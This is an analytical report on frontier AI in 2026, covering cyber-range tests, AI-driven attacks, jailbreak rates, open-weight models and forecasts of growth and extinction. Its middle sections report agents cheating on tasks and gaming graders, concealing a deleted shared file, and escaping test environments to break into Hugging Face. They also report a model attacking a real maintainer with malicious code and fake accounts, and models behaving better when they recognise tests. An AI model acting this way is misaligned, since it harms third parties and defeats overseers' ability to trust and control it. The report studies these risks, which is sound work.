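In cybersecurity, an AI agent can both describe an attack and carry it out, so there is no such gap between knowledge and practical skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, tests their hacking skills on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an agent can do no real damage.

Progress on these ranges was very fast in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence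 agency, reviewed its design. The table gives the results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
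| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The agents had no human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, though. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The median attack took 15 hours, which would give a good security team plenty of time to notice an intruder. But small firms often have no such team, and an attacker can afford to fail often, since $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts at $168 each.

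Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump in a second outside test, which used real software and hardware. Success on the hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

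### Real attacks in the autumn of 2026

Criminals and spies were also using AI more. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more of these attacks since September. Attackers were taking automated tools that security professionals use to test their own defences and running them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI gave a similar warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to October or earlier and describes targets worldwide, including governments and police forces. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, the US cybersecurity agency had already responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

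These attacks were much less sophisticated than the ones on AISI's range. None of the weaknesses exploited were new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Organisations have had the NCSC's advice for years, but many still don't follow it.

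Neither agency published a count, and the attacks they know about may be unrepresentative. The current tools are easy to detect, so the reports would miss stealthier ones. Some of the rise could come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Still, two governments independently described the same change within two weeks of each other, so the change is probably real.

Defenders are using the same abilities. For two weeks, AISI staff had several leading models search a test version of their own research platform for security mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial in government cyber defence. These individual cases show that defenders can already use AI to search for faults, but without a comparison group they don't show whether human testers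 would have found the same ones.

Fully automatic defence is less mature. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because organisations can't yet rely on AI systems to respond to attacks by themselves. This matches the earlier example of the program with 100 flaws. Nobody knows how long the dangerous period will last.

### How often AI agents cheat

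The argument about loss of control assumes that training can reward conduct nobody wanted. Researchers can test this by giving an agent an ordinary task and a chance to cheat. The security company Gray Swan does so in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

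Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results for 20 models. The table shows some of them as of early December 2026.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
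| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Modern training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating, since one leading model cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent of runs, an agent has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 such tasks. Gray Swan's graders may also miss some cheating. A low score could mean that a developer has trained its model to be honest, or that the model cheats more subtly or recognises that it is in a test.

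A model can score well on a hard test by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, all five models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers who miss this will overestimate what a model can do and how far they can trust it.

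Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the cause in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often. This is direct evidence that training can make a model favor its grader over its users or developers. But commercial models do receive safety training, and seeking a high grade is not evidence that a model has a goal that lasts beyond the task.

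Cheating can also spread between agents, which matters because companies increasingly run them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The behaviour carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to look at. The cheating rate there was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent among those that had seen nothing.

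Vaid told some of the agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round. An agent could reasonably read that instruction as permission to cheat, so I would not use this figure to estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The comparisons between groups are more convincing because the groups differ only in what the agents have seen. They weaken the reassuring idea that, in a large team of AI agents, the good behaviour of the rest would dilute one agent's misbehaviour.

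### Agents that attacked outside organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states its view in its title. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for that view, because the agents committed a serious break-in apparently just to get a high score.

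*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports another incident that month, in which Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during a test by AISI. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so ordinary users would not have had the same system. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

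When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately, so a failure to recognize harm does not fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also described the scenario as a test more often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

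These incidents strengthen part of the argument about loss of control. Agents with an ordinary goal deceived people, broke rules and escaped their test environment because this helped them reach that goal. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes the UK case as part of a growing problem of control. No one has reported that the agents tried to prevent people from correcting them or to stay in operation after the task, and people discovered what they had done. The last premise of the argument, that AI systems will become able to resist correction successfully, remains a prediction.

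Ordinary users report much smaller problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them as causing negligible or minor harm and 3.4 per cent, or 121 cases, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about failures than successes. We also don't know how many tasks agents completed in the same period, so the collection is more useful for showing what goes wrong than how often. The largest named category, at 43 per cent of the reports, is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than it was asked to. Only 6 per cent involve gaming a score.

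### How developers try to separate uses

A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask an AI model the same question, so developers combine several methods to tell them apart. They train models to refuse clearly dangerous requests. They also run filters, usually smaller AI models, that read the conversation and block it if it becomes dangerous. Developers can also close the accounts of people who keep making dangerous requests.

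These defences have improved but still fail. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models of 2025. Gray Swan now finds that a single attempt to get round the safeguards on biological weapons succeeds 2.9 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at the lower rate would have a 77 per cent chance of at least one success.

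Attempts to get round safeguards are not independent, though. In contest data published by Gray Swan, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages designed to break models' safeguards, an average of more than 1,200 each. About 2.8 per cent of the messages worked, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter of them, ever succeeded. Getting round safeguards seems to be a skill that most people lack, which helps if the main worry is untrained attackers. A successful message also yields only one answer, and the laboratory trial shows that someone with an answer can still be far from finishing an experiment.

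Filters that block dangerous questions mainly affect honest users, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose people send a model 10 million questions about biology and 100 of them come from someone planning harm. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 legitimate ones. A less strict filter would block fewer researchers but let more attackers through.

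Developers can reduce this trade-off by checking who the user is. The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code and help fix it, but it refuses advanced offensive work, such as writing a program that shows a flaw can be exploited. Defenders need such programs to convince a manufacturer that a flaw is real, so OpenAI is gradually relaxing the limits for defenders it has vetted. Vetted access works well for a hospital or a large university, but less well for a student, an independent security researcher or a laboratory in a country where the company cannot easily check credentials. It also fails when someone resells access, as the NCSC says some people already do.

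Screening DNA orders protects against misuse at a later stage. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity and purpose. This works whichever AI model the customer used, and it leaves everyone free to ask AI models questions. Scientists who study dangerous germs to develop tests and vaccines have to wait while the company checks their orders. Screening has long been voluntary in most countries, so an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't do it.

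### Why openly released models are harder to restrict

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can then leave out the filters, and they can train the model further so that it no longer refuses requests. The developer can't close anyone's account or recall the copies.

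Open release lets a hospital analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and lets a university study how a model works or adapt it for a field too small to interest a large developer. It also makes useful AI much cheaper. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one run on a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with a Claude model and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price also helps attackers, which is one reason the NCSC found open models behind the autumn's attacks.

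Developers can make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that this made the missing knowledge much harder to restore with further training and hardly reduced the model's general abilities. However, the model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it in a document. The method also suits knowledge about particular germs better than hacking skills, which are largely the same as those needed to write and repair software.

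For now, the main protection is that the best open models are behind the best closed ones. AISI put the lag in cyber tasks at 6 to 10 months in 2025. The Decoder reports a lag of about four months for recent models, or seven on AISI's earlier simulated network. If a lag of four to seven months applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills between March and June 2027. AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps, so it could take longer, but a hospital that needs a year to replace an insecure system should not rely on the extra time.

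## Surveys and forecasts of growth and catastrophe

A survey can measure only what people believe. Experts' beliefs are useful when nobody can measure the thing itself, because experts may know things that no model includes. Normally we would also check how accurate their past forecasts were. When a reliable weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time.

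Nobody can use the outcome to judge which forecast of human extinction was right. Extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and survival would reveal little. Suppose one group puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and another at 0.38 per cent, and a reader finds them equally credible. If humans are still alive in 2100, the reader should raise the chance that the second group was right only from 50 to 50.7 per cent.

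Forecasts of growth are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe because governments publish growth figures, but checking a forecast for 2050 still takes decades. A forecast that depends on a condition, such as very fast progress in AI, can be scored only if the condition is met.

### Five groups and three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on growth. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitical questions. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

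Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

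On average, the economists assigned these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the rapid scenario and the group's median forecasts of annual US growth.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth if rapid, 2025–29 | Growth if rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
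| AI company staff and policy researchers | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent is slightly above most official and private forecasts of about 2 per cent. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast for TFP growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2050. The typical economist surveyed therefore thinks AI could outperform people at most work and still fall short of the economists' own threshold for transformative AI of 3 to 5 per cent.

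Their most common explanation for this was that new technologies spread slowly, as electrification did. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. They expected bigger changes in employment and the distribution of wealth. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI accounting for about 10 million of the lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of all wealth, up from 71 per cent.

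These medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. The economists' typical range for growth in 2045–49 under the rapid scenario was 1 to 7 per cent. The survey's website also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn answers towards those rates.

### Disagreement about effects or about arrival

Two economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much growth it would bring. Suppose both expect 2 per cent growth without rapid progress and 4 per cent with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.6 per cent. If both instead give it a 20 per cent chance, but one expects it to bring 3 per cent growth and the other 7 per cent, their forecasts are 2.2 and 3.0 per cent.

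Karger and colleagues used this distinction to break down the spread in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84 per cent of the spread. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16 per cent, and disagreement about the likelihood of each level for 0.3 per cent. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about what level AI will reach but largely agree about its economic effects.

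The 0.3 per cent was almost bound to be small, though, because the median economist expects rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 10 to 30 per cent would therefore add only 0.2 points to the overall forecast. The date of AI's arrival would matter far more among people who expect it to bring 20 per cent growth. Respondents may also have interpreted the rapid scenario differently, and the method would count those differences as disagreement about economics.

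Karger and colleagues collected their answers between October 2025 and February 2026, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis or broke into the hardest simulated networks. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence of how opinions were changing. In February 2026 the median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in Karger's sample. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5 per cent in both. The panels had different members, so economists may not have changed their minds, but the results suggest that they could come to think the rapid scenario much more likely without expecting much more growth.

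### The public and the companies

Korinek and colleagues questioned their 10,980 US adults less directly. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight mental tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job. They put the median answers into their model, which gave a GDP about 8 per cent higher in 2030 than without AI, or roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year.

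When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.4 per cent in total, almost the same as recent growth. Perhaps people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they sense obstacles that the model leaves out. The two samples also differ, but it would be unwise to quote either result as what Americans expect without saying how the researchers got it.

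AI company leaders expect far larger effects. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent, well above the range that most of Karger's AI specialists considered likely. Even in the rapid scenario, these specialists typically gave only a one in ten chance that growth in 2025–29 would exceed 6.5 per cent. In 2025 Amodei also suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years, whereas the economists' median forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario was 6 per cent. Company leaders see new models before anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also need investors to believe in very large returns.

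Some of the most extreme published figures are model outputs that nobody offers as a forecast. Epoch AI's GATE model gives growth of 30 per cent a year with its default settings, but Ege Erdil, who led the work on it, said he did not personally predict that for the United States over the next ten years (quoted in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*).

### Estimates of extinction

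The best-known figure for extinction comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents estimated how likely machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people were to have good or bad long-run effects. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and 10 per cent to "extremely good". The median for the extremely bad outcome had also been 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022.

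Each researcher also answered one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent when the question concerned AI advances in general and 10 per cent when it concerned people's inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the two groups differed little, with 47 per cent of the first and 51 per cent of the second giving a chance of at least 10 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median.

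The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

| Group | Median chance |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risk | 2% |
| AI specialists | 3% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 4.75% |

The AI specialists' estimate of the risk of human extinction is eight times the superforecasters', and the tournament results can't show which group is right. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and human extinction never has. Specialists know the technology better, but some of them probably chose their field because they were already worried about AI.

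Both sets of answers are now old, and a later survey drew much more worried people. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters through social media and its newsletter to make predictions about 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. These answers reflect the sort of people who follow the AI Digest, so they don't show that researchers in general have become more worried since 2023.

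Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers open questions about their fears. Only 3 per cent raised existential ones. This is compatible with the 2023 results, although it seems to point the other way. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may well first mention fraud or lost jobs, which seem much more likely.

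### Who answers, and what they are asked

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisers invited about 20,000 people. Roughly 14 per cent answered. If others stayed away for Dietterich's reason, the survey overstates concern. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could not compare respondents' opinions with those of people who never replied.

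Karger and colleagues had a lower response rate, ending up with 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted, or 2.5 per cent. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and continent made little difference, though only two of the economists were from the group the researchers classed as well known.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of respondents. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. For the question about tasks, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away when researchers had to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they had to give a probability for a given year.

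The effect can be extreme when the probabilities are very small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier study by the institute in which the wording of a question about existential risk changed the answers by a factor of 750,000, the difference between 5 per cent and one in 15 million. It would be a mistake to treat the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, or anyone else's figure, as accurate to the second decimal place.

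The post's main complaint was that the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of the three scenarios as the closest match, but had reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected this. Karger's 14 per cent is open to a similar misreading, because respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match. If AI in 2030 far surpassed people at mental work but lagged in robotics, a panel might choose the moderate scenario.

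### How earlier forecasts turned out

Short-term forecasts of AI progress can be scored, and there are now enough of them to show some patterns. The table gives the median predictions for the end of 2025 from the AI Digest's 421 forecasters.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
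| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted progress in mathematics and software well but underestimated progress in hacking. They also greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Most did not expect OpenAI to raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" that year, which it did. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Skill at predicting next year's test scores therefore doesn't help us decide whose longer-term forecast to trust.

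Experts who expected slower progress have been less accurate. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one version of the test.

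The experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues also gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, which is about 6 per cent a year if the chance is constant. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved within about a year. That miss alone could be bad luck, but together with the programming test it suggests that the experts tend to underestimate AI progress.

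People at the other extreme have overestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. The predicted pace was so fast that three-quarters of it is still much closer to their view than to the median expert's, at least on what AI can do. None of these results tests the predictions about catastrophe.

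### Changes of mind in 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The project made a larger revision on 10 November.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

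Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and a guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent.

A surprise this large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also means that either the August model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, AI itself would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the conclusion. Several simpler extrapolations in the same update give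 dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but most use recent trends in the same few companies, so they are not independent confirmation.

*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that models are learning to game their training. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Neither statement includes a probability, and some people might call a 10 per cent risk "high".

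Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That median would have been a bold forecast three years earlier. The definitions differ, but the median dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job.

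Financial interests don't fully explain forecasters' views. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, yet he expects full automation later than many people who want to slow AI down. Organisations that study AI risk also depend on donors who take the risk seriously, and Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of that work, paid for Karger's survey. A financial interest is a reason to examine the evidence for a forecast more closely, but it isn't proof that the forecast is wrong.

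### Why the same people expect great benefits and great danger

Many AI researchers see a chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. In a 2022 survey, AI specialists gave a higher probability of extinction than superforecasters did, and in Karger's survey they also forecast higher long-run growth. This is indirect evidence that the two forecasts are linked, because neither survey asked the same people for both a growth rate and a chance of extinction.

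Different beliefs about how capable AI will become are enough to produce the pattern. Two people might agree that very capable AI, if it arrives by 2040, has a 50 per cent chance of causing an enormous boom and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one of them thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by then, that person would put the chance of a boom at 40 per cent and of a catastrophe at 8 per cent. If the other thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, those figures fall to 5 and 1 per cent. They would seem to disagree about safety, but they disagree only about how soon the technology will arrive.

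Many of AI's useful abilities are also dangerous, so anyone who expects the benefits sooner has reason to expect the dangers sooner too. This is why the AI Futures Project, immediately after forecasting shorter timelines, called for pausing or slowing the most advanced AI development.

People can expect AI to cause rapid growth without expecting catastrophe, or the reverse. The economists in Karger's survey mostly accept that AI could become very capable but doubt that it would make the economy grow much faster. Others might expect rapid growth and think AI will be easy to control. The researchers in the 2023 survey also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Faster progress would make 39 per cent most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent said the same of slower progress, and the rest preferred the current speed.

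People can worry about lesser harms without believing that AI will become superhuman. In the same survey, 86 per cent of researchers said that the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, many more than thought extinction likely. An economist who expects AI to add a tenth of a percentage point to growth can consistently share that concern.
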